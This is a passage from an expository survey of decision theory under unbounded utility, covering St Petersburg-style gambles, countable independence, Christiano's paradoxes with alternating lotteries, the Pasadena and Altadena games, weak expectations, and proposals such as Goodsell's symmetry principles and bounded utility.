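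The theory can't rank G against any other option, even a penny. Wakker knows of no sensible way to rank all acts whose expected utility is infinite or undefined, and he considers completeness the most questionable condition in decision theory. But it is hard to keep the excluded gambles from affecting other choices. If a person thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a stranger will give them a free ticket for G, whatever they do, then every option has infinite expected utility and the theory can't rank any of them. The theory is usable only if the person assigns low enough probabilities to extreme outcomes, and Pascal's mugging raised the same difficulty.

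### Three gambles with the same prizes and probabilities

Suppose we keep G and unbounded utility but give up continuity. Seidenfeld and colleagues give an example in which a problem arises if we still assume, as we might expect, that two gambles are equally good when they offer the same prizes with the same probabilities.

Let Z be the ordinary St Petersburg gamble. Before the game, someone tosses one extra coin, which doesn't affect the other tosses. If the extra coin lands heads, the gamble X₁ pays twice what Z pays and the gamble X₂ pays 2 units. If it lands tails, X₁ pays 2 units and X₂ pays twice what Z pays.

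| First heads in the game | Z | X₁ and X₂ if the extra coin lands heads | X₁ and X₂ if it lands tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 2 | 4 and 2 | 2 and 4 |
| Toss 2 | 4 | 8 and 2 | 2 and 8 |
| Toss 3 | 8 | 16 and 2 | 2 and 16 |
| Toss n | 2ⁿ | 2ⁿ⁺¹ and 2 | 2 and 2ⁿ⁺¹ |

X₁ pays 2 units with probability 1/2, because the extra coin lands tails half the time. It pays 4 units with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on. These are the same prizes and probabilities as in Z, and the same is true of X₂. But in every row, X₁ and X₂ together pay 2 units more than two copies of Z:

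X₁ + X₂ − 2Z = 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 2 − 2 × 2ⁿ = 2.

The differences X₁ − Z and X₂ − Z always add up to 2 units. Yet if X₁ and X₂ are each as good as Z, it seems that each difference should be worth nothing.

If the game stops after ten tosses and pays nothing when none lands heads, Z is worth 10 units and X₁ is worth about 11. X₁ is worth more because it has a 1 in 2,048 chance of paying 2,048 units, a prize that Z doesn't offer. X₂ has a similar advantage, and together the two advantages make up the 2 units. With a higher limit on the number of tosses, the extra prize is larger and less likely, but it still adds one unit. The full game has no last toss and so no extra prize, but the combined advantage of 2 units remains.

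Seidenfeld and colleagues use Bruno de Finetti's theory, in which a person names a fair price for each gamble and will buy or sell any multiple of it at that price. If a gamble is worth more than any finite amount, the person only has to be willing to buy it at every finite price. Prices are coherent if no finite set of these trades guarantees a loss. Two gambles count as equally good when the fair price of their difference is zero. Someone who finds X₁, X₂ and Z equally good must therefore be willing to sell both X₁ − Z and X₂ − Z for nothing, and will lose 2 units whatever happens.

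The problem arises even when the expected utility is finite. Let W be the gamble that pays n units with probability 1/2ⁿ, which has an expected utility of 2. De Finetti's theory allows a person to price W at 2 + b, with b > 0, because the extra b doesn't lead to a sure loss on trades involving W and gambles with a limited range of prizes. We can again use an extra coin to construct two gambles with the same prizes and probabilities as W. One pays 1 unit more than W on heads and 1 unit on tails, and the other does the reverse. Together they always pay 2 units more than W. If all three have the price 2 + b, coherence requires 2(2 + b) − (2 + b) = 2, so b must be zero.

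A defender of lotteries, who thinks only the prizes and their probabilities matter, can reject de Finetti's way of comparing gambles. The difference X₁ − Z is itself a gamble, which changes the player's total by 2ⁿ units on heads and by 2 − 2ⁿ units on tails. It has no expected utility, and the defender can accept that X₁ and Z are equally good but deny that their difference therefore has zero value. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory ranks lotteries but doesn't require us to add or subtract their prizes.

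But we can restate the problem without any addition. Suppose a third coin decides whether the player gets X₁ or X₂. The player still has the same prizes and probabilities as in Z. If the first heads comes on toss n, the player has an even chance of 2ⁿ⁺¹ units or 2 units, which is worth 2ⁿ + 1 units, while Z pays 2ⁿ. The new gamble is therefore one unit better than Z however many tosses the game takes. The defender must say that one gamble can be better than another for every possible number of tosses without being better overall.

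Seidenfeld and colleagues conclude that rational preferences over such gambles can't depend only on probabilities and utilities. Anyone who accepts an upper limit on utility can reject the example, because Z can't exist under such a limit.

### Independence for infinitely many prizes

Russell and Isaacs argue that the defender shouldn't accept this. According to Savage's *sure-thing principle*, if one option is at least as good as another given each possible answer to some question, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better given one of the answers, it is better overall. The principle applies to questions with finitely many possible answers. The *countable sure-thing principle* extends it to questions whose possible answers form an endless list, such as "How many tosses did the game take?", provided each answer has some chance of being true.

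Preferences over the St Petersburg gamble violate the extended principle. Suppose A and B are tickets for two separate games. Once we learn the result of A, A is worth some finite amount, so B is better. This is true for every possible result of A, so by the principle B is better than A before we learn anything. But the same reasoning about the result of B makes A better than B.

*Infinite Prospects* illustrates the cost with a character called Lin, who values every dollar equally. She owns ticket A, and someone across town offers her ticket B plus $100 for it. The round trip costs $50, so the swap would leave her with B and an extra $50, which she prefers to A. (If she didn't, she would have to prefer A plus $50 to B, and we could tell the same story with the tickets reversed.) When she arrives, she learns that B has won $16. She now prefers to keep A, as she would whatever B had won, so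 she goes home $50 poorer.

Lin could avoid this by predicting her own change of mind, but then she would pay to avoid information. Suppose the owner of B is coming to tell her the result of A, and will then offer to swap tickets if she pays $100. Lin knows she will accept, since A will turn out to be worth only a finite amount. She now considers that swap worse than keeping A and losing $50, so she pays $50 to cancel the meeting, though she could have attended it, refused the swap and kept her money.

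For the same reason, Lin would reject the advice of a friend who shares her values and initial beliefs but has already seen the result of B. Whatever that result is, the friend will tell her to keep A, but Lin would rather commit to the swap.

One reply is that Lin should make a plan and stick to it. Russell and Isaacs object that decision theory would then guide only the choice of the plan. Another reply is that Lin's earlier and later selves are like two different people, who may each act rationally and still do badly together. This might excuse her, but it would equally excuse someone who violates the ordinary sure-thing principle and loses money in a finite case.

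Some philosophers argue that in infinite cases, rational people may choose an option even though another is certain to be better. This is plausible when there are infinitely many options and each is worse than another one. But Lin has only a few options, and staying at home with A is certain to leave her better off than making the trip and keeping A.

These replies show that the countable principle is about as well supported as the finite one. They don't help against someone who rejects the finite principle, as many critics of independence do.

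For lotteries, the corresponding principle is *countable independence*. If we replace parts of a lottery, even infinitely many of them, with others that are at least as good, the new lottery must be at least as good as the original, and better if any replacement is better. G violates this principle. If we replace each prize in G with a ticket for G itself, which is better than the prize, the result should be better than G. But a gamble that always leads to G has the same prizes and probabilities as G.

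### A lottery better than itself

Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, gave a similar proof that doesn't assume completeness, transitivity or a utility function. It uses an infinite series of outcomes O₀, O₁, O₂, …, each more than twice as good as the last, meaning that each outcome is worse than a 50/50 gamble between the next one and O₀. Utilities of 0, 1, 3, 9, 27 and so on would fit. Let L be the lottery that gives O₀ with probability 1/2, O₁ with probability 1/4, O₂ with probability 1/8, and so on.

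1. Replace O₀ with an even chance of O₁ or O₀, replace O₁ with an even chance of O₂ or O₀, and continue in the same way. Each replacement is better than the original outcome, so by dominance the new lottery is better than L.
2. The new lottery gives O₁ with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, O₂ with probability 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and so on. The remaining probability of 1/2 goes to O₀. This is the same lottery as L.

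L is therefore better than itself. A version of the proof with penalties as well as prizes needs only a weaker form of dominance.

This proof rearranges only probabilities, which are never negative and add up to 1, so their order does not affect the total. Rearranging some other infinite sums can change their totals.

A better objection is that ordinary independence allows only finitely many replacements. After k replacements, the lottery differs from L only in that a chance of 1/2ᵏ⁺¹ that would have led to O₀ now leads to Oₖ. With the utilities above, this improvement is worth 1/4 of a unit after one replacement, 3/8 after two and 9/16 after three. After infinitely many replacements, the improvement has vanished, like the extra prize in X₁. Someone can therefore accept every finite stage but deny that the completed series of replacements makes the lottery better. They must then give up dominance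 for lotteries like L, or exclude such lotteries as Wakker does.

### Infinite value without endless doubling

Russell and Isaacs show that countable independence rules out any endless series of lotteries in which each is at least twice as good as the last, measured from the same baseline. They call the absence of such a series *Limitedness*. Countable independence doesn't quite require utility to be a bounded real number, because some outcomes can still be infinitely better than others. In their example, Maggie prefers any chance of a trip to the aquarium, however small, to a guaranteed trip to the park, and prefers the park to staying at home. These are the only outcomes, so the doubling can't continue forever.

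Maggie's preferences violate continuity, but a list of numbers compared lexicographically can represent them. The same is true of the preferences of someone who refuses any risk of death for an extra dollar. More generally, complete and transitive preferences satisfy countable independence exactly when such lists, possibly infinitely long, can represent them using bounded numbers. If we add continuity, a single bounded number is enough. The case for bounded utility therefore depends on continuity as well as countable independence.

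The lists can continue downwards without end but not upwards. A person can rationally give today's happiness priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever, but cannot rationally give each day's happiness priority over that of the day before. Nothing about the two attitudes seems to make one rational and the other irrational, and Russell and Isaacs admit that they find this result surprising.

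They are also unsure whether to accept countable independence. The philosopher Vann McGee objected that if utility is bounded, a person should give up a thousand years of bliss for a Snickers bar today, provided the bliss starts far enough in the future. His objection assumes that the bar adds the same amount of utility however happy the person's future is, which someone with bounded utility can deny.

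A second example doesn't need this assumption. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne imagine a man called Methuselah. For any chance above zero, he prefers that chance of enough extra years to a dollar for certain. Unless some finite lifespan is infinitely better to him than a dollar, we can construct a St Petersburg gamble from his preferences. He would give up any finite lifespan to play it, even though he is certain to win only a finite lifespan, and he could end up paying to avoid information as Lin does. Russell and Isaacs find Methuselah's preferences reasonable and their consequences troubling, and don't claim to know which judgement is mistaken.

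## Games whose prizes and penalties both grow without limit

The St Petersburg gamble has only prizes, so it is clearly better than getting nothing. When a game also has penalties that grow without limit, it can be impossible to say whether it is better than getting nothing. In 2022, Christiano used such a game to derive a contradiction from a series of indifferences.

### Christiano's proof from indifferences

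Let O be a neutral outcome, such as things staying as they are. The other outcomes have utilities of 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on relative to O, each twice as far from O as the last and in the opposite direction. The lottery L gives these outcomes with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on.

| Utility of the outcome | 1 | −2 | 4 | −8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
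| Utility × probability | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 | 1/2 |

A gamble that gives one of these outcomes with probability 2/3 and the next one with probability 1/3 is exactly as good as O. For the first two outcomes, 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−2) = 0. For the second and third, 2/3 × (−2) + 1/3 × 4 = 0. The proof pairs the outcomes in two ways:

1. Pair the first outcome with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on. The first pair has a total probability of 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, and two thirds of this belongs to the first outcome, so the pair is a neutral gamble. The other pairs, with probabilities 3/16, 3/64 and so on, are neutral too. L therefore always leads to a gamble as good as O, so L is as good as O.
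2. Now set the first outcome aside, and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on. These pairs are also neutral. Let R be the lottery that remains when the first outcome is removed. R always leads to a neutral gamble, so R is as good as O. But L is an even chance of R or an outcome better than O, so L is better than O.

No preferences can satisfy all four of the principles behind this proof:

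- *Transitivity*, as before.
- *Intermediate mixtures*. If X is better than Y, an even chance of X or Y is better than Y and worse than X.
- *Homogeneous mixtures*. If every lottery in a series is as good as some outcome, any mixture of those lotteries is as good as that outcome, even if the series is endless.
- *Unbounded utility in both directions*. There is an endless series of outcomes, alternately good and bad, in which a half chance of each exactly offsets the one before.

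The proof doesn't assume completeness or the full independence axiom. It does assume that the person has preferences about lotteries with infinitely many outcomes.

### Proofs that do not need exact indifference

Christiano has another proof that doesn't require the outcomes to balance exactly, because each one more than outweighs the last. Suppose the utilities are 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with the same probabilities as before. Pairing the first outcome with the second gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−3) = −1/3, and every later pair is also worse than O. But the first outcome alone is better than O. If we pair the second with the third instead, we get 2/3 × (−3) + 1/3 × 9 = 1, and every later pair is also better than O. The lottery is therefore both worse and better than O.

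This proof replaces homogeneous mixtures with a weak form of dominance. Under this principle, a lottery is better than a fixed outcome if every part of the lottery is better than that outcome, and worse if every part is worse. The proof that a St Petersburg-like lottery would be better than itself needed a stronger principle, which compared each part with a different lottery.

In a third version, the utilities are 1, −2, 7, −14, 31, −62 and so on. Every pair in the first grouping is worth 0. In the second grouping, the first outcome and every pair are each worth 1. So the lottery is no better than an outcome worth 0 and no worse than an outcome worth 1. Here we need only transitivity and the principle that a lottery is at least as good as an outcome if all its parts are, and no better if none of them is.

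These three proofs don't apply to someone whose utility has a floor but no ceiling, though the earlier one-sided proof does. They also don't apply to someone who first minimises suffering and uses pleasure only to break ties. This person's suffering and pleasure may both be unlimited, but no chance of pleasure can offset a chance of suffering, so the series of outcomes that the proofs need can't exist.

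### Why the contradiction needs infinitely many outcomes

Each indifference in the first proof compares O with a gamble on two outcomes. The utilities 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on satisfy all these indifferences. We could also add the outcomes one at a time, since a new outcome always fits an existing utility scale. The person therefore has consistent preferences over every gamble with finitely many outcomes.

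Suppose L stops after four outcomes and gives O with the remaining probability of 1/16. The first grouping has two neutral pairs, so the shortened lottery is worth 0. In the second grouping, the first outcome contributes 1/2, the middle pair contributes nothing, and the unpaired fourth outcome contributes 1/16 × (−8) = −1/2. The total is again 0. If we stop after five outcomes, both groupings give 1/2. However many outcomes we include, the two groupings agree because we count any unpaired outcome at the end.

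The full lottery has no last outcome, so every outcome after the first has a partner in both groupings. No unpaired outcome is left to cancel the first outcome's half unit.

The conflict also appears if we assign L a value of v units. L is an even chance of R or an outcome worth 1, so if R has a value, independence implies that value is 2v − 1. R is therefore worth −1 if L is worth 0, and L is worth 1/2 if R is worth 0. L and R can't both be neutral, although each is made up entirely of neutral gambles.

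### The Pasadena and Altadena games

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a related puzzle in 2004. In their *Pasadena game*, someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, the player wins 2ⁿ/n units of utility when n is odd and loses 2ⁿ/n units when n is even. The *Altadena game* has the same rules, except that every outcome is one unit better for the player.

| First heads | Probability | Pasadena payoff | Payoff × probability | Altadena payoff |
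|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Toss 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Toss 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 11/3 |
| Toss 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 |
| Toss 5 | 1/32 | 32/5 | 1/5 | 37/5 |

If we add the contributions to the Pasadena game's expected utility in the order of the tosses, we get

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − … = ln 2,

or about 0.69. But suppose we add two losses after each gain:

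1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Subtracting the first loss in each group from the gain before it leaves 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the original sum.

Other orders can produce any total. The gains alone add up to infinity, and so do the losses. To reach 100, we add gains until the total passes 100, then losses until it falls below 100, then more gains, and so on. The terms shrink toward zero, so the total settles at 100.

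The game's value shouldn't depend on the order in which its payoffs are listed, even though the order of the tosses might seem the natural one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Nover and Hájek imagine that the payoffs are written on a stack of cards, one for each possible number of tosses. If someone drops the cards and picks them up in a different order, the game is still the same.

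Neither the Pasadena game nor the Altadena game has an expected utility, so comparing expected utilities can't explain why the Altadena game is obviously better.

Mark Colyvan replied in 2006 that whether to play the Pasadena game is an ill-posed question, and that we should use dominance as well as expected utility. Hájek and Nover defended the question in *Perplexing expectations* (2006). Like the St Petersburg gamble, the game can disrupt ordinary choices. In an example from Hájek and Michael Smithson, someone can't use expected utility to choose between pizza and Chinese food if either meal has even a tiny chance of leading to a Pasadena game.

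Terrence Fine proved in 2008 that the standard axioms allow someone to give the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games any finite values, and even to value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game. The axioms do fix the effect of changing finitely many payoffs. For example, raising the first Pasadena prize from 2 to 4 must add one unit to the game's value, because that prize has a probability of 1/2. But turning the Pasadena game into the Altadena game changes infinitely many payoffs, so the axioms don't connect their values. Each game behaves like a new outcome, whose utility can be any number.

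Hájek and Nover think this freedom reduces the standard theory to absurdity. In *Complex Expectations*, they call for new axioms that would rule out preferring the Pasadena game.

### Weak expectations

Easwaran (2008), in *Strong and weak expectations*, suggests that the value of playing a game once may depend on what happens when someone plays it many times. For an ordinary gamble, the average payoff converges to the expected utility with probability 1 as the number of plays increases. If someone plays the Pasadena game forever, the average payoff will almost certainly rise above any given number at some point and fall below it at another, so it never converges.

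However, if we fix the number of plays in advance and make it large enough, the average will very probably be close to ln 2. A game has a *weak expectation* of μ if, for any margin of error, the chance that the average of n plays differs from μ by more than that margin approaches zero as n grows. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2 and the Altadena game has one of 1 + ln 2, so the Altadena game is better by one unit by this measure.

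Someone who agrees in advance to play the Pasadena game a huge number of times, and pays one unit per play, will almost certainly lose money overall. But if they may stop whenever they like, they can wait for a run of luck that leaves them as far ahead as they want. Easwaran argues that the result for a number of plays fixed in advance should guide a person who plays only once.

Sprenger and Heesen, in *The Bounded Strength of Weak Expectations*, object that this argument ignores the small chance that the average will be far from ln 2. If we can ignore any sufficiently small chance, we could ignore only the worst averages. The remaining losses would be limited and the gains unlimited, so the repeated game would be infinitely good. If we instead ignored only the best averages, it would be infinitely bad. Sprenger and Heesen reply to the suggestion that we treat gains and losses evenly by saying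 that it assumes what the argument has to prove, that one way of ignoring small chances is better than the others.

In *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, Alexander (2011) uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may also be a very poor guide to the value of a single play.

Some games don't have a weak expectation. In Bartha's *Arroyo game*, the payoffs are 2, −3, 4, −5 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/6, 1/12, 1/20 and so on. Their contributions are again 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on, but extreme payoffs are more likely than in the Pasadena game. The chance that a payoff exceeds a million units in either direction is one in a million. A million plays therefore have a 63 per cent chance of including at least one payoff large enough to move the average by more than a unit. The chance is still about 63 per cent for a billion plays and payoffs of over a billion. In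 the Pasadena game, the corresponding chances are about 6 per cent and 3 per cent, and they keep falling as the number of plays grows.

### Comparing games without adding up their payoffs

Colyvan's *relative expectation theory* (2008) compares two games by averaging the difference between their payoffs. The Altadena game always pays one unit more than the Pasadena game, so it is better by one unit. The theory also works if the Altadena game pays slightly less than the Pasadena game when the first heads comes on the hundredth toss. Dominance no longer applies, but the average difference is still almost one unit. But the theory can't compare the Pasadena game with O, because the differences between their payoffs are just the Pasadena game's payoffs.

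Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) relies on *stochastic dominance*. One gamble stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of utility and a higher chance of reaching some level. Stochastic dominance ranks the Altadena game above the Pasadena game without calculating any sums. But neither the Pasadena game nor a certain 100 units dominates the other, so the theory permits choosing either. The Pasadena game pays more than 100 units only about once in 1,500 plays, so many people would want a theory that recommends the certain 100.

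In *Symmetries of Value*, Goodsell (2025) gets more definite answers by adding two symmetry principles to completeness, transitivity, independence and stochastic dominance. If we stretch or shift all the payoffs of two gambles in the same way, the better gamble should remain better. If we turn every gain into an equal loss and vice versa, the better gamble should become the worse one. Gambles with an expected utility already behave this way, and Goodsell extends the pattern to gambles without one.

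These principles give Christiano's lottery L a value of exactly 1/4. The lottery R has payoffs of −2, 4, −8 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so it is L with every payoff doubled and reversed. The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose L is better than 1/4 of a unit. By the symmetry principles, R is worse than −1/2.
2. L is an even chance of 1 or R. By independence, it is worse than an even chance of 1 or −1/2, which is worth 1/4. This contradicts step 1.
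3. If we suppose that L is worse than 1/4, the same reasoning shows that it is better. By completeness, L must be exactly as good as 1/4.

With a further continuity assumption, the Pasadena game is worth ln 2. To show this, Goodsell increases each of its penalties from 2ⁿ/n to 2ⁿ/(n − 1). This makes the game worse by 1/2 + 1/12 + 1/30 + … = ln 2. The outcomes of the new game contribute 1, −1, 1/3, −1/3 and so on to the expectation. The symmetry principles imply that this game is worth 0, so the original is worth ln 2. The Arroyo game is also worth ln 2, although it has no weak expectation.

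Goodsell proves that all these assumptions are consistent. But the proof shows only that a complete ranking exists and gives no way to construct one, so we may not be able to use it to compare some other pair of games.

The hyperreal numbers that Ord uses for infinite rewards can also represent the values of such games. Ord adds the contributions in order of the size of the payoff and treats the result as a hyperreal number. For L, the running total alternates forever between 1/2 and 0, so the result is 1/2 on some constructions of the hyperreals and 0 on others. Ord counts a claim as definitely true only if it is true on every construction, so it is indeterminate whether L is better than O. An equal average of the two results would be 1/4, which matches Goodsell's answer. Ord mentions averaging as a possibility but says a suitable average is hard to define.

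The order of addition still matters on this approach. Adding by size of payoff gives the St Petersburg gamble a value of about log₂ω, while adding toss by toss gives ω, which is infinitely larger.

### Restricting the lotteries

Scott Garrabrant, a mathematician, replied to Christiano that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theory only needs preferences over a set of lotteries that contains every *finite* mixture of its members. The set doesn't have to contain every infinite mixture. It may still contain some lotteries with infinitely many outcomes, such as the one that gives n units with probability 1/2ⁿ. But it can include every neutral pair in Christiano's proof and leave out L, which is an infinite mixture of them.

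We can allow only lotteries whose expected utility would stay finite even if we counted every loss as a gain. The order in which we add the terms then makes no difference. This rules out L, since 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2 + … is infinite, and the Pasadena game, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite too. Any finite mixture of allowed lotteries is also allowed, and an allowed lottery stays allowed after we learn that an event with positive probability has occurred.

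The LessWrong essay *Utility need not be bounded* defends a similar restriction by comparing expected utility to integration. Mathematicians define integrals for simple functions, extend the definition as far as they can, and accept that some functions have no integral. On this view, some gambles likewise have no expected utility.

Like Wakker's similar restriction, this one means that the theory can't be used to advise someone who thinks L might describe their actual situation. Christiano replied to Garrabrant that this problem arises for a well-known way of assigning probabilities, which gives higher probability to hypotheses that a short computer program can describe. A short program can describe a game with enormous payoffs, so the probabilities fall too slowly to keep expected utility finite. Anyone with unbounded utility that a computer can calculate must therefore reject this method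 or lower the probability of each hypothesis according to its stakes, as in one reply to Pascal's mugging.

A stricter rule would allow only lotteries with finitely many outcomes. Christiano doubts that this rule is compatible with unbounded utility. Suppose a person could face infinitely many different decisions during their life, each with finitely many outcomes. Their parents' choice of how to raise them affected all those decisions, so it had infinitely many possible outcomes. If instead there are only finitely many outcomes altogether, one of them is the best, so utility is bounded.

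### Giving up a principle about mixtures

One can instead allow L and reject the principle of homogeneous mixtures. Goodsell's theory does this and is consistent, so rejecting the principle is enough to avoid the contradiction while keeping transitivity, independence and unbounded utility.

The drawback is that people can lose money for certain. Suppose someone values L at 1/4 and pays 0.2 units for a ticket. They then learn which pair in the first grouping contains their outcome, but not which of the two it is. Whatever the pair, the ticket is now worth exactly nothing to them, so they will sell it for 0.01 units. They have lost 0.19 units, which they could have predicted from the start.

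Valuing L at 0 moves the problem to R, which must then be worth −1. The person would pay 0.9 units to get rid of a ticket for R. Once they learn which neutral pair contains its outcome, they would take the ticket back if they were paid 0.01 units. They end up with the same ticket and 0.89 units less.

They could avoid these losses by making a plan and sticking to it, as Lin could have done to avoid her wasted trip across town. A defender can also say that every theory has strange consequences in cases like these, so the cases are weak evidence against any one theory. Christiano answers that such cases also arise outside exotic games. He became unhappy with unbounded utility when he considered questions such as how valuable it is to speed up technological progress, because he could not get coherent answers if value increased in proportion to the number of people.

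Christiano originally suggested that someone committed to unbounded utility could respond more drastically and stop using probabilities to describe uncertainty. The person would have preferences about uncertain situations directly, without first turning them into lotteries. This would require a new decision theory, and Christiano only suggests that someone could build one.

### Accepting bounded utility

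If utility has both a ceiling and a floor, the series 1, −2, 4, −8 and so on cannot continue indefinitely, and every lottery has an expected utility. But these bounds also lead to the timidity about very large gains and losses described earlier.

Bounded utility also gives weak expectations a clearer role. Suppose the Pasadena payoffs are in dollars, and several people each have a bounded utility for money that always increases with the amount. They may disagree about how much a single game is worth. But Sprenger and Heesen prove that if these people are offered the average payoff from many games, the sure amount each considers equally good approaches ln 2 dollars, about 69 cents, as the number of games grows. Nobody has to ignore small chances, because extreme averages become less likely and their utilities are bounded.

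This answers the puzzle about money, but Nover and Hájek stated theirs in units of utility. Someone with bounded utility can only reply that no such game is possible. Christiano considers bounded utility by far the easiest solution, but points out that whether utility is bounded depends on what a person wants. Someone may find that every good outcome is outweighed by some bad one, even at half the probability, and that every bad outcome is likewise outweighed by some good one. Proving that these preferences lead to a contradiction doesn't show which outcomes they should care about less.
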